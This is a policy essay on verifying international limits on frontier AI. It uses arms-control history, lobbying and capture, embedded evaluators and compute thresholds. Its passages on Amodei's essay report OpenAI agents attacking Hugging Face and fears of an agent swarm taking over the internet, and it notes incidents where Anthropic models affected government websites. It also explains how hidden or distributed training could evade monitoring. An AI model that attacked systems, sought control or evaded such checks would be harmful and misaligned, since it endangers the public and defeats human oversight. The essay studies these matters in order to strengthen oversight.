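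The experiment did not lead directly to a complete ban. Van Der Vink and Paine (1993) argue in *The politics of verification* that opponents had exaggerated the uncertainties of seismic monitoring, and that the main obstacle was several American administrations' desire to keep developing weapons that required tests. They clearly favoured a ban, but the timing supports their account, since testing ended only after the Cold War did. The Soviet Union conducted its last test in 1990, and the US Congress imposed a moratorium in 1992.

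The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty followed in 1996. It provides for 321 monitoring stations, 16 laboratories and on-site inspections, and drew heavily on the work of the Group of Scientific Experts. On 13 October 1999, the US Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48. Opponents argued that the network would miss small tests, a problem that better seismographs could reduce. They also argued that the United States might one day need to test old warheads to be sure they still worked, a concern that better verification could not resolve.

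The network improved. In 2006, while still incomplete, it detected North Korea's first nuclear test, which had a yield of less than one kiloton, far below the five kilotons that experts had settled for in 1958. The Senate did not take up the treaty again, and it is still not in force. But the United States did not resume testing in the quarter-century after the Senate's vote, even though it had not accepted a legal duty to refrain, partly because it had found other ways to maintain its warheads.

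### Battleships

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were beginning an expensive race in battleships. Together with France and Italy, they signed the Washington Naval Treaty in 1922. It limited the total tonnage of their largest warships, in a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3 for the United States, Britain and Japan. It also stopped most construction of these ships for ten years and required the navies to scrap many they already had.

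The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had no inspectors, but governments could follow construction in open shipyards, and they all wanted to save money. The limits on battleships largely held, though the navies soon competed in cruisers instead, and several Japanese cruisers were heavier than the treaty allowed. Japan's leaders would no longer accept a smaller fleet than those of the United States and Britain, so in 1934 they announced that Japan would leave, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936.

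Japan then built the two largest battleships in history behind fences and screens, and the US Navy did not learn their true size until after the Second World War began. The shipyards of the 1920s had been easy to watch partly because nobody tried hard to hide them. Today's data centres are visible in satellite photographs for the same reason, and a government that wanted to hide a new one would build it differently.

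### Biological weapons

President Richard Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969, three years before the Biological Weapons Convention banned them worldwide. The convention included no inspections, which the Soviet Union would probably have refused. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its secret weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people, many in institutes that officially did civilian research. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected that the anthrax came from the plant but could not prove it. Western governments learned how large the programme was only when a senior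 scientist defected in 1989. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

The United States, Britain and Russia agreed in 1992 to visit each other's biological sites, but the visits ended within a few years, largely because Russia would not open its military laboratories.

Negotiators spent six years on a protocol that would have added declarations and inspections to the convention. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch a determined violator and would endanger trade secrets and defensive research. Daley adds that countries disagreed about export controls. The American objection was partly reasonable, since a laboratory can remove evidence of forbidden work much faster than a country can remove a missile silo.

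The convention may have helped keep the United States out of a race it had already decided to leave. But it had no checks on compliance, and it did not restrain a government that saw an advantage in cheating and ran little risk of discovery.

### The INF Treaty

President Ronald Reagan and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned all US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and its inspections were the most intrusive that the superpowers had yet accepted.

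Soviet policy had changed in several steps before that:

- In August 1985, a few months after coming to power, Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests without waiting for the Americans.
- In July 1986, American scientists from a private group set up seismographs near the main Soviet test site by arrangement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences.
- In September 1986, the Soviet Union agreed to let foreign inspectors check military activities on its territory at short notice.
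- In February 1987, Gorbachev stopped insisting that a deal on these missiles had to wait for limits on American missile defences.

None of these steps needed new equipment. Gorbachev wanted to spend less on weapons and improve relations with the West, and the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986 had shown him how much secrecy could harm the Soviet Union.

Inspectors checked the initial missile lists, watched soldiers destroy the missiles and visited bases at short notice. For 13 years, each side also kept inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, about 1,850 of them Soviet.

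The banned SS-20 looked very much like the permitted SS-25. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told them apart with a neutron detector. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so they gave off different patterns of radiation. Leaders signed the treaty before some of the verification equipment was ready. The X-ray machine for missiles leaving Votkinsk began work only in 1990, more than two years after the signing.

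Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, as the treaty had planned. In 2014, the United States, relying on its own intelligence, accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied this and accused the United States of violations. The United States spent years pressing Russia to comply, then withdrew in August 2019. American officials also complained that the treaty did not restrain China, which had built many missiles of the banned type. The United States had detected the Russian missile, though slowly, but nothing it did brought Russia back into compliance.

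### New START

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. Because satellites can't count the warheads on a missile, the treaty allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year. Inspectors could choose a missile at a base and count its warheads, which the hosts covered to hide their design. The two governments also exchanged detailed lists of their forces twice a year and notified each other of thousands of movements and other changes.

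These methods worked for nine years. What happened next had little to do with their quality:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2020 | Both sides halt inspections because of the Covid-19 pandemic |
| August 2022 | Russia, now at war in Ukraine, refuses to resume them |
| February 2023 | Russia suspends the treaty but promises to keep to its limits |
| March to June 2023 | The United States stops sharing data and notifications |
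| February 2026 | The treaty expires |

The limits seem to have held for almost six years after inspections stopped, which counts against the idea that restraint always needs working verification. But doubt grew. The US State Department reported in early 2025 that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and might have gone slightly over it at times. On-site inspections might have let the United States determine whether it had.

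Russia had offered to keep to New START's main limits after the treaty expired, but Washington wanted a "better" agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions reports of an informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they talked. After those six months, a source told Kommersant that no dialogue was taking place. According to *El mundo lleva meses en un vacío nuclear* (2026), from the Russian state outlet RT en Español, Washington insisted on counting China's weapons, while Moscow wanted to count the combined forces of NATO.

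In late September, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that US-Russia arms control talks should have started "yesterday" because they would take a long time (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). On 19 November, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin declared in Shenzhen that they would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no date and promised no cuts (Renshaw and Hunnicutt 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). China has long resisted formal nuclear talks, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller.

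New START is the best available test of whether ready verification tools are enough. The US and Russian governments let the treaty lapse in February 2026, even though they had trained inspectors, a common data format and procedures they had used for years. They could have restarted that system much faster than anyone could build one for AI.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Were the tools ready? | Did the rivals hold back? |
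|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922–36 | No inspectors, but open shipyards | Yes on battleships, less so on cruisers |
| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | Only for larger tests | Yes, for nearly three years |
| Complete test ban, 1963 | No | No agreement |
| Partial test ban, 1963 | Yes, without inspectors | Yes, but testing moved underground |
| Biological Weapons Convention, from 1972 | No | The United States did and the Soviet Union did not |
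| INF Treaty, 1987–2019 | Partly; engineers finished them after signing | Yes, until Russia's violation |
| Comprehensive test ban, 1999 | Mostly | No ratification, but no American tests |
| New START, 2011–26 | Yes | Yes, until the treaty expired |

Ready verification tools were not always necessary or sufficient for an agreement. They seem to have mattered most when leaders already wanted a limit and needed to decide what it should cover, as in the partial test ban. No case in the table shows unwilling leaders changing their minds because a tool became available. Better instruments might have led to a complete test ban in 1963, when Kennedy wanted one and Khrushchev at least said he did, but Wiesner's doubts about the Senate make that uncertain.

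### Where AI differs

Superpower agreements often depended on rough parity, as SALT I did. Daley warns that AI may offer no comparable basis for restraint if the winner of the race could gain a lasting monopoly. The United States and China are also far from parity in chips. Parity is not essential, since the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States under the INF Treaty. But Gorbachev chose to accept those unequal cuts, and Japan, which had accepted a permanently smaller fleet in the 1922 naval treaty, left it once its leaders objected.

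The superpowers could sign the INF treaty before finishing the inspection equipment because missiles change little in two years. That order would be hard to repeat with AI because it develops so quickly. Fujimoto and Benz, drawing on an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, warn that AI could change substantially while diplomats are still negotiating. If leaders suddenly wanted an agreement and engineers then needed two years to finish the verification tools, the models the agreement was meant to prevent might already exist.

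Nuclear inspectors could also rely on physical signals that both sides understood, such as neutrons and seismic waves. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot tell from a model's files whether it will obey orders in a war. The computing behind a model is much easier to observe than its behaviour, and it goes on for weeks, while a nuclear test is over in a moment. Engineers can also redesign chips and data centres to make them easier to check, whereas seismologists had to work with the rock under the Soviet Union.

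AI is more like biology than missiles because it has many civilian uses. Intermediate-range missiles have none, so banning them did not hurt the civilian economy. Limits on AI training could affect hospitals, banks and software companies as well as armies. The most encouraging precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. International inspectors have since inspected ordinary chemical plants thousands of times. Chemical companies helped negotiators work out how to protect trade secrets, and most of their business did not depend on the banned weapons.

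Arms inspectors have also dealt with private companies before. The American factory that Soviet inspectors watched in Utah belonged to Hercules, which made its missiles for the US government, and the government could stop ordering them. AI developers, by contrast, sell to customers all over the world, own or rent the data centres that inspectors would visit, and employ many of the people who know how to check them.

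## Companies, agencies and regulatory capture

A president who wanted a verified agreement would need companies to let inspectors in, Congress to pay for the American share of the system, and the armed forces to reveal something about their own chips. The fourth premise of the argument for verification tools is that these domestic actors would let leaders act on what the tools showed.

### Capture, lobbying and advice

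Regulatory capture occurs when public rules come to serve the firms or agencies they should govern. It can make rules too weak or too strict. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it can keep competitors out.

Lobbying is an attempt to influence a rule, while capture is one possible result. A developer that tells Congress how long a training run of 10^26 operations takes is giving expert advice, as long as officials can check the figure and are free to ignore it. If the developer then hires former congressional staff to argue for a legal threshold of 10^26, it is lobbying. Congress has been captured only if it gives in to the pressure and picks a number that an official with the same facts and no stake in the company would have rejected. Capture is hard to prove because nobody can observe what that official would have done. Showing that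 a company gains from a rule is not enough, since sound rules can also benefit companies, as seat-belt laws benefited seat-belt makers.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, adopt a distinction between advice and control from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found the study of technological risk. Starr thought that in a democracy, experts should estimate a risk and public institutions should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power he recommended an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level of risk people accept in daily life. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that no public body has agreed on such a limit for AI, so developers have been deciding for themselves how much risk is acceptable.

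### Money spent in Washington

American companies must report what they spend on lobbying the federal government. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report, gives figures for four AI developers in the first half of 2026. OpenAI nearly doubled its spending and Anthropic nearly tripled its own. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) covers a wider group of technology companies. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta was the largest spender in the third quarter.

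Election spending is much larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts gifts to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, and to groups that don't disclose their donors.

| Who spent it | When | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 technology companies and their trade associations | January–March 2026 | $20 million | Issue One |
| OpenAI | January–June 2026 | $2.22 million | Digi.no |
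| Anthropic | January–June 2026 | $3.53 million | Digi.no |
| Microsoft | January–June 2026 | About $5 million | Digi.no |
| Google | January–June 2026 | About $6.5 million | Digi.no |
| Meta | July–September 2026 | $5.9 million | Gold |
| AI companies, executives and investors, on elections | Before the 2026 midterms | Over $180 million | Campaign Legal Center |

By the second quarter, Anthropic alone was spending more on lobbying than Nvidia (Stan, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, 2026). Lobbying by major AI companies rose sharply again in the third quarter, when both parties were criticising the industry and new rules looked more likely (POGO, *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, 2026).

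*What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that super PACs backed by OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz want to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. But the $180 million in election money also includes money from Anthropic, which says it opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes rigorous federal ones. The total shows how much the industry cares about the rules, but not that it agreed on them or got the ones it wanted.

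### China as a reason for fewer rules

Baker and colleagues cite a 2024 press report that technology lobbyists seemed to have turned Congress away from regulation by arguing that strict safety rules would give America's lead to China. In the following months, senior legislators from both parties opposed prominent safety proposals, and some mentioned competitiveness. The timing is consistent with the charge that companies use the race to defeat rules, but legislators may have believed the argument without lobbying.

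Politicians still use it. In September 2026 the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, opposed a moratorium on AI development, warned about China and said companies were responsible for making their products safe (Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*).

Khlaaf and Myers West find the same reasoning in military AI. They say developers cite a race with China to justify using models that would fail ordinary safety engineering. They also point out that Starr developed his limits during an actual nuclear arms race, so a race does not by itself force a country to lower its standards. This history doesn't show how often a company's warnings about China changed an official's mind.

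Companies also cite China when they want more rules. Chhabra, of Anthropic, told the Senate in December 2025 that access to advanced chips and chip-making tools was the most important controllable factor in whether China caught up. Export controls on both would also suit Anthropic commercially. The journalist Alex Shultz similarly calls distillation, which the company campaigns against, a commercial concern and not a threat to national security (Shultz 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*).

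### Companies that ask for limits

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter about AI systems that automate AI research. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to pace progress together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The letter calls for the ability to slow down, not for a slowdown, so people who disagree about whether to slow down could sign it.

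Amodei went further in September. In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer. Amodei feared that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed three steps:

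1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking the problem of verification seriously.

The government's help matters because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back a product. Even if OpenAI and Anthropic could check each other perfectly, a private deal to slow down might be illegal. According to Saunders, Congress had already written the kind of antitrust bill the companies wanted, but the bill due for a vote that week was about who pays for electrical substations.

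According to Shultz, Amodei also wrote that any American slowdown should be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian countries. If the United States is six months ahead and slows to half speed while China continues at full speed, China catches up after 6 / (1 − 0.5) = 12 months. The Americans make six months' progress in that time, so they gain six extra months for safety work, the same length as their lead. Slowing down less would make the lead last longer but would still yield only six extra months. If China verifiably slowed to half speed as well, this limit would disappear. Verification tools could therefore make a large difference to someone who reasons as Amodei does.

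Amodei's terms would still be hard for Beijing to accept. In November, he again supported both talks with China and "holding the line on export controls" (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). If relief from those controls is what China wants most in return for slowing down, a leading American supporter of pacing opposes granting it.

The November essay outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improving AI, and pacing of the frontier. Amodei suggested that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and that the government be able to block training or releases (VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). He opposed a complete pause because he thought it neither feasible nor desirable.

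Other chief executives backed parts of this. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the September essay within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported its direction. On 30 November, the day Amodei published the second essay, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Hassabis endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control. These proposals differ, and a company gives up very little by agreeing that somebody should set limits.

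### Sacks's charge

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". He argued that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while companies that make many small custom models cannot. In September he had told the leading companies to slow down if they wanted to, without asking for anything in return. Instead of requiring government approval, he would rely on product liability, which makes companies pay for harm their products cause (Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He also called the fear of AI "a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026).

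A fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a small developer's revenue. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a developer with $10 billion in revenue pays 0.2 percent of it and a start-up with $50 million pays 40 percent. But the start-up pays nothing if the law exempts it, so the burden on small developers depends heavily on where the law sets the compute threshold for exemption.

In October, Sacks attacked a draft bill by Anthropic that set the threshold at 10^25 operations, warning that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). A run of that size would take about 7 million hours on an H100 chip at 40 percent of its top speed. At a rental price of $2 an hour, it would cost $14 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford. A run of 10^27 operations would cost $1.4 billion. Congress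 could address this part of Sacks's objection by setting a higher threshold and raising it as chips become cheaper.

An international treaty strict enough to stop a determined government from building superintelligence in secret might put far more small companies under inspection than Anthropic's bill would. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would ban runs above 10^24 operations, and a run of that size costs about $1.4 million at the same price.

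A speed limit could also protect the leaders, even if compliance cost little. If every developer advances at the same reduced rate, the company in fourth place stays fourth. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

The evidence about Anthropic's motives is mixed. The company made a real sacrifice by delaying the main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks before any law required it. It has also decided to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, about a fifth of the delay Amodei wants the law to impose on everyone. This behavior fits a company that fears losing ground to its rivals, but it also fits one that cares more about the proposed law than about the danger.

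Anthropic's bill also proposed that federal law override state AI laws, and defined a catastrophe as an incident that causes at least 50 deaths. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the company's policy officials retreated from parts of the bill after a backlash. California and other states already define AI catastrophes by the number of deaths, so the bill's definition is weak evidence of self-interest. Overriding state laws would be more useful to a company that wanted a single, lenient regulator. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, has accused OpenAI of also wanting to block state rules.

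Like Sacks, Noah (2026) worries about capture. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, a column in the left-leaning *New Republic*, Noah calls Trump foolish for rejecting regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

### What ready tools would change

Ready-to-use verification tools would test the stated objection of companies that oppose limits because of China. The tools would address the fear that China would cheat, but not the fear that it would gain even if it complied. If a company had warned of Chinese cheating for years and then opposed a verified limit for some other reason, it would have shown that cheating was not its main objection. The company could still defeat the limit, because politicians rarely demand that lobbyists stick to one argument, and it could say that inspectors would steal its models.

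Once verification tools existed, companies that support limits could no longer ask only for research into pacing. They would have to accept or reject particular inspections of their own data centres.

The tools would also give operators of large sites an advantage. If each monitored site needed a sealed room and guards costing $5 million a year, the annual cost would be $50 per chip at a site with 100,000 chips and $5,000 per chip at one with 1,000. Governments could reduce this advantage by letting small operators share a facility or by paying for the equipment.

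Firms that make monitoring devices would have a reason to exaggerate how well the devices work and to lobby for a standard that only their own product meets. Both would be harder under rules that specify what the evidence must show and allow any device that withstands testing by people trying to defeat it. Baker and colleagues note that chip makers could also gain if checks on how foreign customers use chips replaced bans on sales to whole countries. They also warn that verification could concentrate information and power, and suggest limiting it to very large computing projects and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

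### Evaluators inside AI companies

Embedded evaluators are a small test of what happens when a verification method becomes available. Their job is to check whether a company follows its own safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei called them the key to verifying any promise about pacing and compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks.

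Anthropic committed to the idea on 12 September 2026 without waiting for other companies. About five weeks later, in *An update on independent evaluators*, it announced that six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. It gave its other evaluators less access and less freedom to publish.

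OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. The four organisations publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

On 29 September, shortly before the first of these announcements, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia made a looser promise at the White House. They signed a one-page accord that called for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump described it as "morally binding". Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, and Amodei called it only "a start".

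Amodei attended a gathering with Trump in late September without mentioning safety incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. Anthropic told officials about the incidents on 8 October. One of those officials told Curi that the company had been "hiding the ball", while Anthropic said it had briefed the government once its reviews were complete. Giving independent evaluators the right to report incidents themselves could make the timing of disclosure less dependent on the company.

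The evaluators' case supports a modest version of the fourth premise. A company whose chief executive wanted checks accepted them within weeks, and a competitor then accepted a narrower form. Amodei says such practices spread through hiring. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become more interested in it. But the companies chose their own evaluators, none of whom works for a rival, and inviting six people from an American non-profit is much easier than inviting six from the Chinese government.

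### Secret programmes, Congress and the courts

Armed forces and intelligence agencies would probably ask to exempt their secret work. An exemption for certain customers would be almost impossible to police, because an operator could label any forbidden training run as classified. Exempting certain buildings and limiting their computing capacity would be safer. If the exempt sites held the equivalent of 10,000 H100s in total, they could run many existing models but would need about eight years for a training run of 10^27 operations. Inspectors could stay outside and measure the electricity going in, which should not exceed about 16 megawatts. The limit would have to cover computing capacity as well as electricity, since newer chips do more with the same power. Military officials might still refuse, because a rival could learn something about their plans from the limit alone.

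Secrecy also makes capture harder to detect. In August 2026, the White House reviewed a voluntary framework for vetting frontier models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but did not plan to publish it. Only selected companies would know the details (Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Smaller developers were unhappy, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. They could not compare the rules with what the larger companies had asked for. An international agreement with a secret annex on verification would have the same problem.

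Friedman lists other American institutions that could slow or stop an agreement. Congress controls laws and spending, courts decide disputes over property and constitutional rights, and states influence where companies build and how they get electricity. A formal treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate. A president can instead seek a simple majority in both houses of Congress, as Richard Nixon did for the SALT I Interim Agreement. But no president can promise that the next Congress will keep paying for inspectors.

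Inspections of private property can take a long time to arrange even after the Senate approves a treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the law governing inspections of American chemical plants until October 1998. The law allowed inspectors to obtain a warrant if an owner refused them entry. Verification equipment that engineers could install within months might sit unused for longer while lawyers argued about access. Congress could pass such a law in advance, but VandeHei and Allen noted that it had passed no new AI safety law in the eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay.

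A domestic law would also support an international agreement, because audits and risk assessments produce records that inspectors could later check. The product liability that Sacks prefers mostly produces evidence after something has gone wrong.

### China's decision-makers

There is far less evidence about how China would decide. Chinese companies don't publish American-style lobbying reports, so the spending table above has no Chinese equivalent, but companies may still influence decisions. Much of the argument between ministries also happens in private.

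Friedman, an outside commentator, argues that the Chinese state is good at financing infrastructure and directing companies but poorly suited to independent auditing, honest disclosure of military-linked work and credible limits on the Communist Party's discretion. If that is right, a Chinese leader who wanted an agreement could overrule a reluctant company more easily than an American president could, but would find it harder to convince foreigners that the company had obeyed. Friedman also thinks the Party values AI for keeping social order. If so, its security services might insist on exempting surveillance systems, though no public Chinese proposal shows what exemptions they would seek.

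China's commerce ministry, foreign ministry and internet regulator have all spoken publicly about AI or chips, but it is unclear from their statements which of them would have the most say over inspections, or whether the Party leadership would listen to any of them. Huawei and other national champions could gain from a rule that allowed only Chinese-made monitoring equipment in Chinese data centres, but they could lose if a deal let better American chips back into China.

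China has its own version of the argument that safety rules help the rival. Baker and colleagues report that Beijing retreated from stricter AI proposals amid discussion that failing to develop was "the greatest threat to security". If China could verify American restraint, that argument might weaken where it rests on fear of the United States.

Chinese negotiators might not know everything they would have to declare. During the SALT talks, a Soviet general reportedly asked an American delegate not to discuss the details of Soviet weapons in front of the Soviet civilians. If China's diplomats know as little about its military data centres, they could unknowingly submit a false list of chips.

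## Fast-changing technology, sudden political shifts and the case for building early

The fifth premise of the argument for verification tools is that an agreement would survive changes in the technology. This is hard because even an accurate list of a country's chips goes out of date as developers learn to do more with each chip. An agreement would also have to survive changes of government. But politics can turn in favour of an agreement too, perhaps within weeks, which is faster than engineers can build the tools.

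### How a compute threshold ages

Negotiators would set a compute threshold to catch models above some level of capability, but the compute needed to reach that level keeps falling. If training efficiency triples each year, the compute needed falls to a third after one year and a ninth after two. A model that takes 10^27 operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10^26 in two years, and its developer would not have to declare it under a threshold of 10^27.

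Hidden sites also get harder to find at the same rate. By Parshall's estimate, a hidden run of 10^27 operations over two years takes about 20,000 H100 chips and 32 megawatts. With a ninth of the computation, the violator needs about 2,200 chips and 3.6 megawatts, well below the roughly 10 megawatts that satellites can readily detect.

Tripling is a round number, and recent progress may be faster. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports a recent estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to. If efficiency used to triple each year and now improves at twice that pace, it rises ninefold a year. After two years, a fixed capability would need only 1/81 of the compute, and the hidden run would fit on about 250 chips. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, so the compute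 needed after two years could fall by a factor of anywhere from 17 to 729.

METR's estimate covers one company's overall progress, so efficiency alone may have improved less. A hidden project would also need to know the leader's methods. Lifland and colleagues think it probably could learn them, because they expect China to be able to steal the training recipe if an American company soon builds an AI that outperforms the best human researchers.

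Outdated thresholds are a smaller problem if leaders fear a rival's lead, because better training methods also help everyone who trains openly and within the rules. They are a bigger problem if leaders fear that any AI above a certain level could escape control, because a threshold that covers such models today may not cover them in two years.

### Computation outside the training run

A developer can also improve a finished model's results by spending more computation each time someone uses it. Suppose a model finds a working attack on a program in 10 percent of attempts. If it makes 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 percent. A limit on training does not prevent this. The method works best where someone can check the answer, for example by testing whether an attack succeeds, and it helps much less with questions of judgement.

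The line between training and use is also blurred. In one common form of training, a model attempts many problems and developers adjust its parameters to favour the attempts that succeeded. Making the attempts is ordinary inference, so a rule that counted only the adjustments would miss much of the computation.

Developers can also spread a run over many sites. If a violator divided those 20,000 chips equally among 40 sites, each would have 500 chips and draw 0.8 megawatts. If efficiency tripled each year, after two years each site would need only about 55 chips and 90 kilowatts. Communication between the sites would slow the run, but a rule written for single data centres would miss it. Inspectors would have to add up each developer's computing across all its sites, including rented ones.

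### Revising the rule

The simplest fix is to lower the threshold on a schedule. A threshold of 10^27 operations that fell to a third of its value each year would be about 1.2 × 10^25 after four years. With H100s renting at $2 an hour, a run of that size would cost between about $9 million and $17 million, depending on how much work the developer got out of each chip. The rule would therefore cover the small developers whom David Sacks wants to protect. The schedule would also set the threshold too high or too low if efficiency grew faster or slower than negotiators had expected.

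The two governments could instead let a joint committee revise the number each year. The number would be more accurate, but every revision would mean renegotiating the original bargain. Friedman lists who sets capability thresholds among the disputes that a shared fear of AI would not resolve.

Another approach is to limit the share of computing power that a company uses for research. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, suggested this to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cited estimates that the leading companies use around half their compute for AI research and development, and argued for cutting that to about 10 percent. Setting such a limit doesn't require guessing how many operations a dangerous model needs, but the limit also becomes less effective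 as total compute grows. If a company cut its research share from half to 10 percent and its total compute tripled each year, it would be using as much compute for research as before after about 18 months.

A rule about how computing is divided between research and customer service requires inspectors to tell the two apart, which is harder than counting chips. But the equipment may be able to adapt. Cankaya designed a system of network taps and recomputation that could serve many rules. It is meant to distinguish training from inference, for example, and to confirm that a data centre runs only approved models. If it works, governments could change what they prohibit without replacing the hardware. This flexibility is a good reason to prefer general tools to a device that tests one threshold, though it would also make the system more tempting to misuse.

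No revision would keep a compute agreement working for ever. With efficiency tripling each year, a training run that needs 20,000 H100s today would need only 16 in about six and a half years. If efficiency grew ninefold each year, that would take a little over three years. Hamamoto reports a similar argument from Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed to the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, that agreements that don't rely on trust stop working once people can train dangerous AI on an ordinary university's computers. Efficiency gains might slow if an agreement also restricted research into better methods, but inspectors would find that restriction much harder to check.

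### Building time against forecasts

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts sharply on 10 November 2026. Lifland and colleagues now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define this milestone roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

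Their main reason is METR's report, from which they calculate that AI itself is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. They then used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive:

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
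| Their full model, limited to cases that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Trend in how well AI chooses experiments | July to September 2027 |
| Trend in how much each gain in ability speeds up software research | July to December 2027 |
| Trend in the research tasks Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Trend in the speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* estimates that verification technology would take one to two years to get ready. A project that began in January 2027 would finish between January 2028 and January 2029. Only the last method in the table leaves enough time, and only if the work takes no more than about 18 months. Hostile testing is hard to speed up. The Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades on ideas for verifying a nuclear test ban.

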